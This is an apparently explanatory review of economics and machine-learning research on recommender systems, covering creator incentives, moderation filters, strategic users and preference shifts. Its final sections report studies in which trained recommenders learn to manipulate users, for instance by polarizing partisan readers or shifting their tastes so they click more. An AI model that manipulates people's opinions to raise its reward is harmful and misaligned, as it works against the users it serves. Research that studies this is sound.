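For any fixed set of items, ranking by engagement produces the most engagement by definition. But the ranking rule also affects which items creators make, so ranking by quality can produce more engagement once creators respond. This can happen when users differ widely in their tolerance for gaming, but not when they are alike.

Under engagement ranking, an item with enough gaming to win over tolerant users drives the others away, so creators have to aim at one kind of user. If there are *N* kinds, a creator can realistically compete for only about one *N*th of the audience, and the effort worth putting into quality is limited to about the value of that share. Under quality ranking, nobody uses gaming and the best item wins every user, so creators put more effort into quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two creators, where gaming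 takes no effort, in which the average quality shown is at most 1/*N* under engagement ranking but 2/3 under quality ranking. With enough kinds of user, and tolerance low enough to limit gaming, engagement ranking also produces less engagement than quality ranking.

A platform would struggle to act on this result because it cannot observe quality directly, though Immorlica and colleagues suggest that occasional user feedback might be a good enough substitute. Engagement ranking can also do better when users differ. In a version of the model about watch time, with two kinds of user whose tolerance is not too different, engagement ranking can leave users better off than random recommendation.

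The model may understate the harm from clickbait because its users can see how much gaming an item contains before they consume it, so they never end up with a utility below zero. Real clickbait often works because people find out what they have clicked on only afterwards.

### When competition serves users well

Yao and colleagues' upper bound of 2 on the price of anarchy is a much more favourable result. In their model, the platform predicts how well each item matches a user, as a score between 0 and 1, and shows the user the *K* items with the highest scores. The user's satisfaction with an item is its score plus a random amount for factors the platform cannot predict, such as mood. The user picks the most satisfying of these items, and its creator earns an amount equal to that satisfaction.

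To derive the limit, let *W* be total satisfaction in equilibrium and *W\** the best possible total. Suppose each creator considers switching, alone, to what they would make in the best arrangement. Because extra content has diminishing returns, the amounts that each new item would add on its own sum to at least *W\** − *W*. A creator rewarded by satisfaction receives at least as much as their item adds, so the rewards from these separate switches would also sum to at least *W\** − *W*. Nobody gains by switching in equilibrium, so the creators' current rewards, which sum to *W*, must be at least *W\** − *W*. Therefore, *W* is at least half of *W\**.

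Longer lists and less predictable users tighten the limit, because a creator's pay then exceeds what they add by a larger factor. For large *K*, the price of anarchy is below about

1 + 1/((1 + *η*) log *K*)

where *η* measures the randomness in users' choices. The possible loss therefore shrinks as lists get longer, but slowly. With *η* at 0.1, the exact limit falls only from 2 for a single recommendation to 1.84 for a list of five. With *η* at 1, where mood matters about as much as the match, it is 1.28 for ten items and 1.14 for a hundred. Yao and colleagues also simulated games with five creators and *η* at 0.1. In the worst of ten games, the price of anarchy was 1.72 with one recommendation and 1.42 with five.

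The two models' results differ mainly because creators earn rewards for different things in each. Yao and colleagues call the creators' reward "engagement", but it is the same quantity as users' satisfaction. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, engagement can rise while users' utility falls. Yao and colleagues also leave out gaming tricks and assume that the platform knows how well each item matches each user.

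Their guarantee fails when creators earn a fixed amount per view, because creators may then make mediocre content for a large group instead of specialist content that a small group would love. The same can happen under the Shapley mediator. The price of anarchy can be arbitrarily high if users see only one item or choose with almost no randomness.

Fixed pay per view is not always so harmful. In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, creators earn 1 per view under every ranking rule, and users do well when the ranking rewards quality. The harm arises when a creator can gain by making users worse off. How often that happens on a real platform depends on how closely the platform's measures track user welfare, and both models assume this relationship.

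### Ranking to sell advertisements

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2025) derives the ranking rule that an advertising-funded platform would choose if it knew everyone's interests and abilities. Each viewer cares about one topic, and paying attention takes effort. Creators want attention, and the quality of their work is their ability multiplied by their effort. The platform mixes content and advertisements in each feed. It has to keep the feed worth watching and give creators enough attention to keep them working.

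Better content lets the platform show more advertisements before viewers give up, so it rewards able creators with attention to encourage them to work hard. It shows the work of the most able creators to everyone, that of middling creators only to people interested in their topic, and that of the least able to nobody. Showing work to everyone mostly benefits creators in popular topics, whose fans get better content and see more advertisements in return. People with less common interests see fewer advertisements but more viral posts they do not care about.

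This rule makes viewers spend too long on the platform and creators of middling ability work too hard, compared with a rule that maximizes total welfare. The harm comes from rewarding creators with viewers' attention, and it occurs even though no creator in the model uses clickbait and the platform never misjudges what anyone likes.

Chen and colleagues find that paying creators money removes irrelevant posts entirely if the platform earns enough from advertisements, relative to how much creators value attention. The platform then profits more from showing an uninterested viewer an advertisement and paying the creator than from showing that viewer the creator's post. If advertising earns too little, some irrelevant posts remain. The model has only one platform, so it does not show whether viewers would leave for a rival with a better feed.

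### The edge of what is allowed

A content filter is a rule or classifier that removes, labels or demotes content. It gives creators a reason to stay within the rules, but not necessarily to stay far within them. On a November 2018 press call, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that people engage more with content as it gets closer to what the rules prohibit, and that this seemed to be true wherever the company drew the line (Facebook, 2018). According to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026), Zuckerberg wrote in a note the same day, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (Zuckerberg, 2018), that people engaged more with such content even when they said afterwards that they disliked it.

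A stricter rule may not stop creators from posting right at the limit of what is allowed. Suppose a post's views are proportional to how provocative it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the platform removes anything above 0.8. A creator who wants the most views will post at 0.8. If the platform lowers the limit to 0.6, the creator will post at 0.6.

Facebook responded by giving posts less distribution as they approached the limit. In the example, if a post at position *x* keeps a fraction 1 − *x*/*L* of its views, where *L* is the limit, the best position is halfway to the limit. The strength of the real effect is unknown, because Zuckerberg described how users respond to borderline posts but did not say how many creators make them deliberately.

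Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since cut back on a related practice, demoting posts that its systems predict might break the rules. In January 2025 it announced that it was ending most of these demotions and would require more confidence that a post broke the rules for the rest. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* quotes the announcement.

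### Adapting to a known filter

*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models filtering as a Stackelberg game with the platform as leader. In the model, users are tempted to follow a harmful trend because it brings visibility. Posts lie on a one-dimensional scale, and a user whose honest post would be at *x* can publish at *z* instead. The user gains *z* if the post passes the filter, and loses *c*(*z* − *x*)² for departing from what they meant to say.

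Without a filter, someone at 0.3 with *c* equal to 1 would move by 0.5, to 0.8. If the filter blocks everything above 0.6, they stop at 0.6. With the same *c*, someone whose honest view is at 0.9 would tone it down to 0.6, because the gain of 0.6 exceeds the penalty of 0.09. If *c* were 10, the penalty would be 0.9, so they would post their honest view and the filter would block it.

Posts again gather at the filter's threshold, but Ahmadi and colleagues treat this as a sign of success, because many of those users would otherwise have followed the trend further. They recommend choosing a threshold that many posts will end up close to, but a filter that cuts through the middle of the posts also blocks many users. In their example, where posts are spread evenly over a disc, making the filter more lenient always lets more posts through, but it discourages people from following the trend more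 at first and then less. Finding the best compromise is computationally hard even for filters that divide posts with a straight line, so they propose an approximate method.

In this model, every move along the scale is a real change in content. In practice, people also disguise posts, for instance by obscuring key words, to change the classifier's score without changing what readers understand. If disguise can lower any post's score by 0.1, a platform that wants to keep out everything above 0.6 has to block scores above 0.5. It then also blocks undisguised posts that score between 0.5 and 0.6, unless their authors start disguising them too.

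### How strict a platform wants to be

The most profitable threshold for removing extreme posts depends on how a platform makes money. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, model users as spread evenly along a scale of extremity from 0 to 1, with everyone posting at their own position. More extreme users gain more from posting, and readers dislike only posts more extreme than their own. The platform removes every post above the threshold, and people whose posts it would remove do not join.

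Suppose reading is worth 0.32 to a user before subtracting annoyance, and posting is worth 0.1 times the user's extremity. With no filter, about 49% of people join, all from the more extreme half of the scale. If the platform removes the most extreme fifth, everyone else joins. A platform funded by advertising wants as many users as possible, so it chooses this filter, a threshold of 0.8. A platform funded by subscriptions does best with a threshold of about 0.46 and a fee of about 0.21. It has fewer users, but they will pay more to avoid extreme posts.

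If posting is instead worth 0.6 times a user's extremity, the advertising platform keeps the same threshold, but the subscription platform stops filtering. It earns more by charging about 0.43 to the most extreme third of users, who value posting highly and see little that offends them. In this model, platforms funded by advertising are therefore more likely to moderate, but those funded by subscriptions moderate more strictly when they do.

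Liu and colleagues find that a platform funded by advertising may have no reason to improve its moderation technology, even though companies often blame weak moderation on imperfect technology. More accurate removal can shrink such a platform's user base. A subscription platform always gains from better technology. When they do moderate, the advertising platform is more lenient than would be best for society and the subscription platform is stricter.

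As a rough check of their model, Liu and colleagues hired people to grade the written policies of 103 social media platforms. Only two did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Platforms funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive policies. Both findings fit the model, but the first is based on only two platforms, and a written policy may differ from what a company enforces.

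### Unequal effects of a neutral rule

Liu and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on which posts are more extreme. In *Spiral of Silence*, Bao and Liu (2025) distinguish toxic language from political disagreement. Users in their model belong to a majority or a minority, and they dislike both toxic posts and posts from the other side. Creators care about the reactions they get. A filter removes toxic posts regardless of their politics, which leaves more attention for civil posts from both groups.

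For a minority creator, more attention can mean more hostility. Suppose, using invented numbers consistent with the model's assumptions, that the majority is 70% of users. People react positively to 50% of civil posts from their own side and negatively to 25%. For civil posts from the other side, the figures are 10% and 65%. Every hundred extra readers then give a majority creator 38 positive and 37 negative reactions, and a minority creator 22 positive and 53 negative. If hostility puts people off posting, some civil minority creators will stop, and the remaining content will lean further toward the majority.

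This result holds only when the groups differ greatly in size and affective polarization, the gap in warmth toward one's own political side and the other, is strong. Showing people more content from their own side would protect minority creators from hostility, but it would also narrow those creators' reach and could make toxic posts more rewarding within each group. An audit that found no political bias in which posts the filter removed would miss the effect, because the missing posts were never written.

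### Hidden posts and unaware authors

Creators can adapt to a filter only if they notice it. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Facebook's classifier hid comments above one score and deleted those above a higher one, so the researchers compared similar comments just above and just below each threshold. People who had a comment deleted and received a warning later broke the rules less often. They also commented less at first, but their activity gradually recovered. Hiding a comment without telling its author had no significant effect.

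Newer trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, also found no change in what people posted. Grüning and Katsaros report two experiments with 100,000 users each, in which the platform hid offensive content from a random half. The first, in 2022, relied on users' reports and cut views of offensive comments by only 12%. The second, which began in November 2023, scored posts as soon as they appeared and cut views of offensive ones by 95%. Neither trial found a difference between the two groups in how often members visited or how much offensive content they posted.

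These trials provide little evidence about whether authors would respond to losing an audience, because Nextdoor randomized viewers, as in an ordinary A/B test, so authors in both groups lost readers alike. The results also don't show that a platform can filter heavily without losing users, because before the second trial only about one in 1,700 of the posts that members viewed was offensive enough for the filter to hide.

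## Models of users and what their clicks reveal

In most models of creators, users have fixed tastes that the platform knows, apart from some random error. Real platforms have to infer users' tastes from behaviour, which can be misleading. Someone may keep watching videos they would rather not watch, or skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want more like it.

### Scrolling past the point of enjoyment

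Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who judges by behaviour will refill the bowl, though the guest may hope someone takes it away. Their model splits each user into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

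During a visit, each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self and takes up time worth 1. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still take time. It would then like to leave, but with probability *p* an item appeals to the impulsive self, which moves on to the next item before the reflective self can act. On average,

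session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value of the visit = (*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wants, and the second covers the unwanted ones that follow. If *q* is 0.9 and *v* is 1.5, the user wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each, so the net value is 5 − *p*/(1 − *p*).

| *p* | Unwanted items | Length of a visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
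| 0 | 0 | 10 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | +1 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

Raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.9 would lengthen a visit from 14 items to 19 but turn the user's net gain of 1 into a net loss of 4. The reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, would foresee the loss, and the user would quit. A platform that raised *p* in small steps would see sessions grow steadily to about 15 items and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". When only *p* varies, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves users with a net value of zero.

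All this happens even if the platform wants its users to be happy. The platform in the model has no conflicting interest in advertising. It makes a mistake because it sees how long people stay but not what they get out of it, and it assumes that people stay longer when they enjoy themselves more. Economists call this assumption revealed preference. It works in the model if *p* is zero and better content raises both *v* and *q*, because users then stay longer only when they want to. A charity that built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed would make the same mistake if it had only the same data. Collecting more clicks doesn't help either, because fast emotional reactions dominate behavioural data, especially when there is a lot of it, according to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026).

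### When longer visits are good news

Gripping content is often better content too. Suppose *v* is 1.5 + *p*, so that more gripping items are more valuable, and *q* is still 0.9. Users are then best off when *p* is about 0.68, where a visit lasts 12 items and has a net value of 9.7, nearly double its value when *p* is zero. But session length keeps rising until *p* is about 0.93, where a visit lasts 24 items and has no net value. Rising engagement therefore accompanies rising welfare up to the first point and falling welfare after it. Session length alone doesn't reveal where that point lies.

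Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even without an impulsive self. With *p* at zero, a feed with *q* at 0.9 and *v* at 1.5 gives visits of 10 items worth 5 in total. A feed with *q* at 0.95 and *v* at 1.2 gives visits of 20 items worth only 4 in total, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for users, it either has a higher *p* or combines a higher *q* with a lower *v*. If no content has a high *p* and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement is close to maximizing welfare.

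Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out which situation it is in:

- It can ask users how satisfied they were after a visit. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching.
- It can count visitors as well as minutes. Longer visits by fewer people are a warning sign.
- It can turn on autoplay and see which topics gain most. If celebrity gossip gains much more than science videos, gossip probably has the higher *p*.
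- It can insert suggested breaks and see whether people leave.

The model treats a break as an item that has no appeal to the impulsive self and little value. Suppose *p* and *q* are both 0.9 and the average value of an item, *v*, is 2, so a visit lasts 19 items and has a net value of 1. If one item in ten is replaced by a break that is worth nothing and never satisfies the wish for more, *p* falls to 0.81, *q* rises to 0.91 and *v* falls to 1.8. A visit then lasts about 15 items, but its net value rises to 4.6. A platform that judged the breaks by engagement would remove them because they shorten visits.

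A longer list of suggested videos is more likely to include a good one, but also more likely to include one that tempts the user's impulsive self. If each thumbnail has an independent 20% chance of doing so, a list of five has a 67% chance of including at least one that does.

The model assumes that the reflective self is the real judge of welfare, which some people would dispute. It also assumes that each item is an independent draw from the same pool and that users can predict how a typical visit will go. It doesn't account for habits or for recommenders that change people's tastes.

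### Engagement that comes from obsession

Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral candidate at Cornell University, has proposed a more harmful version of the chip bowl, which Rand and Hendrix (2025) report in *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms*. While she had an eating disorder, Instagram kept showing her videos about exercise and healthy recipes, even when she opened it for entertainment. She argues that obsession produces more engagement than ordinary enjoyment does, and that the algorithm cannot distinguish the two. It therefore shows her more of the same videos, which feeds the obsession and produces more engagement. She calls the result a cursed equilibrium.

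Firullo adds that each of these videos may be harmless on its own. A smoothie recipe breaks no rule, so a content filter that checks posts one at a time would not normally remove it. In her view, the harm comes from seeing one diet tip after another. If she is right, better filters for individual posts would not help, and platforms would have to assess the whole sequence of recommendations.

Firullo's idea is a hypothesis, and her main evidence for it in the interview is personal experience. It also goes beyond Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which what a user has already seen does not affect how tempting the next item is. Users in that model leave when visits become bad enough, whereas Firullo describes someone who cannot leave. Testing her idea would require measuring the same people's well-being over time and recording what the feed showed them.

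### Clicks that users withhold

Surveys and a laboratory experiment with a music player suggest that many people choose their clicks with future recommendations in mind. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) model this as a repeated game between one user and a platform in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. The platform moves first, as the Stackelberg leader, and commits to an algorithm and a set of user types it can recognise. The user then chooses a rule for what to click on, knowing how the platform will interpret each click. A naive user clicks on whatever they like at the time, while a strategic user chooses the rule that leads to the best feed in the long run.

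Their main example is a film service that sorts users into three types: horror fans, comedy fans and people who like both. To add some invented numbers, suppose the service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and a user likes eight of the horror films and one of the comedies. If the user clicks on all nine, the service eventually classifies them as liking both genres, because in its model horror fans never click on comedies. It then recommends all 20 films equally, and the user likes 45% of what they see. If they never click on the comedy, the service classifies them as a horror fan and shows them almost nothing but horror, of which they like 80%.

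The platform also benefits, because it earns money from clicks and this user now clicks on about 80% of its recommendations. In this example, a platform that keeps its algorithm fixed never does worse with strategic users than with naive ones. The withheld click gives the platform useful information, because its three user types were too crude to describe someone who likes horror and one particular comedy.

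Cen and colleagues show that a platform can't reliably use data collected under one algorithm to predict what strategic users will do under another. Suppose the platform considers demoting toxic films, which include many of the horror films. Based on its records, it would predict that this user has no interest in comedies. But the user avoided the comedy only because of how the old algorithm would have responded to the click, and might behave differently under a new one. Even a richer set of user types, which would normally improve recommendations, can reduce the platform's payoff, because strategic users change their clicks in response.

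A platform might try to avoid this problem by tracking less deliberate behaviour, such as how long people pause on a post. But once users find out, they can scroll strategically too. Cen and colleagues recommend removing the reason for strategic behaviour. They call an algorithm trustworthy if users have nothing to gain by acting strategically and can expect at least some minimum payoff. Better ways to give feedback would help, as would a choice of algorithms. If the horror fan could choose a horror feed, they would not need to hide that they liked one comedy.

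### Steering a feed against temptation

Withholding a click is harder for someone whose impulsive self wants to click. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies such users as they try to train an algorithm that maximizes engagement. A user's reflective self decides whether to start on an item, but the impulsive self decides how long to continue. The users are the Stackelberg leaders, meaning that they commit to their habits first. The algorithm then learns those habits from its data and chooses the response that maximizes engagement.

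In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to them and holds their attention for 10 minutes, while the singer is worth 8 and holds it for 20 minutes. If they always accept the singer, an algorithm that maximizes attention will offer nothing else. To bring the singer's average below the 10 minutes for calm music, they must refuse the singer more than half the time.

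Success depends partly on other users. If enough people want calm music and are known to refuse the singer, the algorithm offers calm music from the start, so they don't have to refuse anything. If most users want the singer, the algorithm offers the singer first. A user who wants calm music can then reveal this only by refusing, giving up 8 now to get 10 instead of 8 at every later step.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the user looks. If they discount each later step by a factor γ, accepting the singer every time is worth 8/(1 − γ), and refusing once is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this condition as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must be longer than

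*r*(*b*) ÷ (*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))

where *r*(*b*) is the value of the rewarding item and *r*(*a*) the value of the tempting one. In the example, the user must look more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 steps ahead. If the singer were worth 9, it would be 10 steps, and if the singer were worth 2, just over one. The burden is heaviest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the rewarding one, although the user also has least to gain then. Users who look less far ahead accept the tempting item every time. They end up serving the algorithm's goal even though they are the leaders in this game.

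A button that shows disinterest can make this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. Suppose pressing it lowers the user's payoff by 1. The user can still accept the singer almost half the time, so the step in which they reveal their type gives them a payoff of about 4 − 1 = 3 instead of 0. The horizon they need falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The button works because it lets users tell the algorithm something without having to give up something they enjoy.

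The task may be harder for real users than in Shirali's model, which assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has perfectly accurate information about their habits. The model also leaves out creators, so nobody makes the tempting items more tempting in response.

### Minorities who exaggerate their tastes

People with unusual tastes may have to work harder to show a platform what they like. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a platform that shows each new user a random mix of content for a trial period and then settles on one kind. The platform is again the leader, and its goals are the same as its users', so any harm comes from the difficulty of communicating preferences.

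In Haupt and colleagues' main example, a majority likes popular items best, a minority likes niche items, and nearly everyone enjoys a third, mainstream kind. The platform assumes that users watch what they like during the trial period. Majority users do, but minority users watch every niche item, including those they don't enjoy, to show that they belong to the minority. They also avoid mainstream items that they would enjoy, because if no niche item came up during the trial, watching a mainstream one would make them look like majority users.

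Avoidance is the better supported of these two predictions. Under the example's ranking rule, the platform treats anyone who has watched no popular or mainstream items as a minority user, so someone who already avoids those items gains nothing by also watching niche items they dislike. Such exaggeration could help only people who watch some mainstream content.

Users who distort their behaviour can make things worse for others like them. If most minority users avoid mainstream items, the platform treats watching those items as a sign that a user is not in the minority, so it is more likely to misclassify a minority user who does watch them. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, everyone in a group that distorts its behaviour would do at least as well if the others in the group stopped. Distortion can also lower total welfare when mainstream items are almost as good as people's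 favourites, because showing everyone mainstream items would serve them nearly as well without giving anyone a reason to distort their behaviour.

Haupt and colleagues propose three remedies. A platform could assume that minorities are somewhat larger than its data suggest, so that users need less evidence to prove they belong to one. It could promise not to learn anything from mainstream viewing, like an automatic private browsing mode. Or it could choose early recommendations that people will probably enjoy but still distinguish between groups. A platform that knew the true mix of tastes and planned for strategic behaviour would do at least as well as one that assumed clicks simply reflect tastes, but real platforms have little data unaffected by strategic behaviour.

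Minorities can lose out even if nobody acts strategically. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, considers a well-meaning platform that gets a noisy measurement of each user's type and shows whichever content is more likely to suit them. If the errors follow a bell curve of the same width for the majority and the minority, minority content gets a smaller share of recommendations as the noise increases, because when a measurement is ambiguous, the best guess is that the user belongs to the larger group. For a minority of 10%, the share falls to about 6% when the standard deviation of the errors is half the distance between the groups.

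Uneven errors can have the opposite effect. Suppose the platform recognises all ten minority users in a population of 100 but mistakes nine of the other 90 for minority users. Ten of the 19 people who look like minority users are, so the platform does best by showing minority content to all 19. Haupt proves that the share of users shown minority content can be anywhere from zero to twice the minority's share of the population. An audit that compared only these two shares could therefore miss the errors, or even find that the minority was doing unusually well.

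### Boosting what other people like

Recommenders also learn about each user from everyone else's behaviour, a method called collaborative filtering. The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and most entries are missing. The platform fills the gaps by assuming that a few underlying patterns explain most of what people like. This is a low-rank approximation, and it discards weak patterns as if they were noise. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, show how this approximation can erase a minority's tastes and how other users can restore them.

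In a simple example, four popular books have 100 fans each and a niche book has nine. Each fan rates their favourite book 1 and the others 0, where a rating stands for any kind of interaction. The strength of a pattern is its singular value, which in this table is the square root of the number of fans, so it is 10 for each popular book and 3 for the niche one. If the platform can learn only patterns stronger than 4, it estimates that nobody is interested in the niche book, including its nine fans. It recommends the right book to all 400 fans of the popular books, but it also recommends a popular book to the nine niche fans, who don't want one.

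Now suppose that ten fans of each popular book help by giving the niche book a rating of 0.5. The strength of the weakest pattern rises to about 4.2, so the platform keeps that pattern and recommends the niche book to its nine fans, whose recommendations improve. The 40 helpers still get their own favourites, which they rate more highly, and nobody's recommendations get worse.

The boost works only under certain conditions. With only 20 helpers, the strength reaches 3.7 and nothing changes. Forty helpers also fail, at about 3.8, if they are all fans of the same popular book, because the platform can partly attribute their interest in the niche book to their interest in the popular one. Helpers must also rate the niche book below their own favourites, or the platform may start recommending it to them. Fedorova and colleagues give a procedure for calculating a suitable rating, which works even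 if the group's estimates are slightly wrong. The group still needs to know a good deal about the platform and other people's tastes.

Users often think of such campaigns as protests. On TikTok, readers have deliberately interacted with posts about books by marginalised authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses. But in the model the platform also benefits, whether its goal is accuracy or engagement. It makes a larger number of accurate recommendations, and the total of all ratings in the example rises from 409 to 429. That increase comes entirely from people interacting with a book they have no personal interest in, and the model leaves out the time and effort this takes.

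Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea with data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and review books. They trained a small language model on the records of 85,238 users to recommend young-adult books published in 2015. For each user, the model had to pick the two books out of four that the user had added to their shelf. On 21,310 other users, it got at least one right 98.8% of the time. But it did much worse for people who liked obscure books when the alternatives were popular.

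The researchers then chose ten little-known authors and altered the training data to simulate a campaign. Among readers whose correct recommendations included one of the 30 most popular books, they had 80% add one of the ten authors' 2015 books to their shelves. In three versions of the campaign, these simulated helpers also interacted with older books by one, three or seven of the authors. Before the campaign, the model recommended each author's book to between 7% and 58% of the test users who had really shelved it. Afterwards, the figure was at least 90% for every author in all three versions. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

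These are large improvements, but each author's figure is based on only 10 to 26 readers. The figures also cover only people who wanted the book, so they do not show how often the model would recommend it to people who didn't. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of the readers of popular books. Fedorova and colleagues expect that smaller campaigns would work too, but they did not simulate any because retraining the model took a lot of computation.

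## Models of preferences and beliefs shifting across a population

In nearly all the models of users described so far, people may change what they click on, but their tastes stay the same. If recommendations can also change tastes, a recommender can raise engagement either by finding items that users already like or by shifting their tastes toward the items it recommends.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call the second route auto-induced distributional shift, which means a change in an algorithm's incoming data caused by its own output. The mix of users can change, or the same users can stay while their interests change. As an example of the first, suppose a recommender predicts clicks correctly 90% of the time for half its users and 60% of the time for the other half, an average of 75%. If its recommendations drive the second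 half away, its accuracy rises to 90% although none of its predictions have improved. Such shifts can be harmless or even the purpose of a system, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the collision it predicted.

### Long-run incentives in short-sighted algorithms

Krueger and colleagues say that an algorithm has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would improve its measured performance. Training may never reveal that incentive to the algorithm. A myopic recommender learns only from the response to its current recommendation, so its training doesn't reward it for changing users in ways that improve its performance later. X's scoring formula is myopic in this way because it adds up predicted responses to one post.

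Krueger and colleagues tested how reliable this protection is with a simple game. In each round, an algorithm either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the one before it. Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the reward in the next round by 1. Cooperating therefore represents any action that gives up immediate reward to change users in ways that raise later reward. An algorithm trained only on its current reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

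The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that runs many copies of an algorithm, regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth, and varies their settings. Each copy still learned only from its current reward. But copies that happened to cooperate ended up in better situations, scored higher and were kept, so large populations often ended up cooperating. Q-learning, another standard method, sometimes failed even without this selection. It kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A company that tests many versions of a ranking model and keeps those with the best user retention applies a similar selection, although Krueger and colleagues did not study that case.

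In one simulation of a news recommender, seeing an article on a topic always increases a user's interest in it, and users return more often if they like the top article. Some shift therefore happens under any recommender. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. In most runs, a single type of user eventually made up the whole audience. Recommenders trained with the population-based method caused more shift than ordinary ones of the same accuracy only when they were right more than 60% of the time.

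One possible remedy is to move each copy to a different group of users at every step, so that it cannot benefit from changes it has caused. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

### Polarizing users to make them click

Some platforms deliberately train recommenders for long-run results using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over many steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse what such training rewards. In their causal diagram, a recommendation can change a user's opinions, and those opinions affect later clicks. The algorithm observes only the clicks.

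They call user tampering "learnable" if the algorithm can raise its expected reward by changing the user's opinions. An algorithm "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect opinions. A simulation can include both worlds, but this definition is hard to apply to a real platform, where the second world does not exist.

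Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that shows a user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing an article from the opposing side raises a partisan user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on experiments in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

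To see how tampering can increase clicks, suppose each right-wing article raises this user's chance of clicking on a left-wing one by five percentage points (an invented figure). Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18, because the user would click on 75% of the last 23. If the user were going to see only six articles, including even one right-wing article would reduce the total. The incentive to tamper therefore depends on users' opinions being able to shift and on a long enough horizon.

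The Q-learning recommender learned this kind of strategy. It first inferred which side a user was on, then showed mostly articles from the other side. In the second half of the session, it showed articles the user now liked more than before. It did the same with partisan users who were not included in its training. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, since nothing it showed could make that user click more.

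The manipulative strategy earned little more than a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a further reason for concern, because training repeatedly led to the manipulative strategy when a nearly equal one was available. The small difference could also mean that a platform would give up little by choosing a safer method.

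### Estimating shifts before launch

A platform could try to predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what people saw and chose. The model infers each person's current tastes and predicts how those tastes will change. The researchers then let a new recommender interact with users simulated by this model.

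Deciding which changes are bad is harder, because people's tastes change all the time. Carroll and colleagues avoid the question by naming two benchmarks they consider fairly safe: the user's starting tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed. They then ask how much the user would have valued the recommended items with those tastes, rather than with the tastes the recommender produced.

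The test used simulated users whose tastes drift toward whatever the feed will satisfy. Users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so moving them toward those tastes makes them easier to serve. The table gives total scores over a session for three recommenders trained and evaluated with full knowledge of how the users behave.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by random-feed tastes |
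|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender gets the most engagement by moving nearly everyone to the same tastes, and what users end up watching would have had no value to them under their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushes people the same way, but less. The third recommender is penalized for showing items that users would not have valued under the two benchmarks, and it avoids most of the shift. It loses about 30% of engagement, which puts it below even the short-sighted recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

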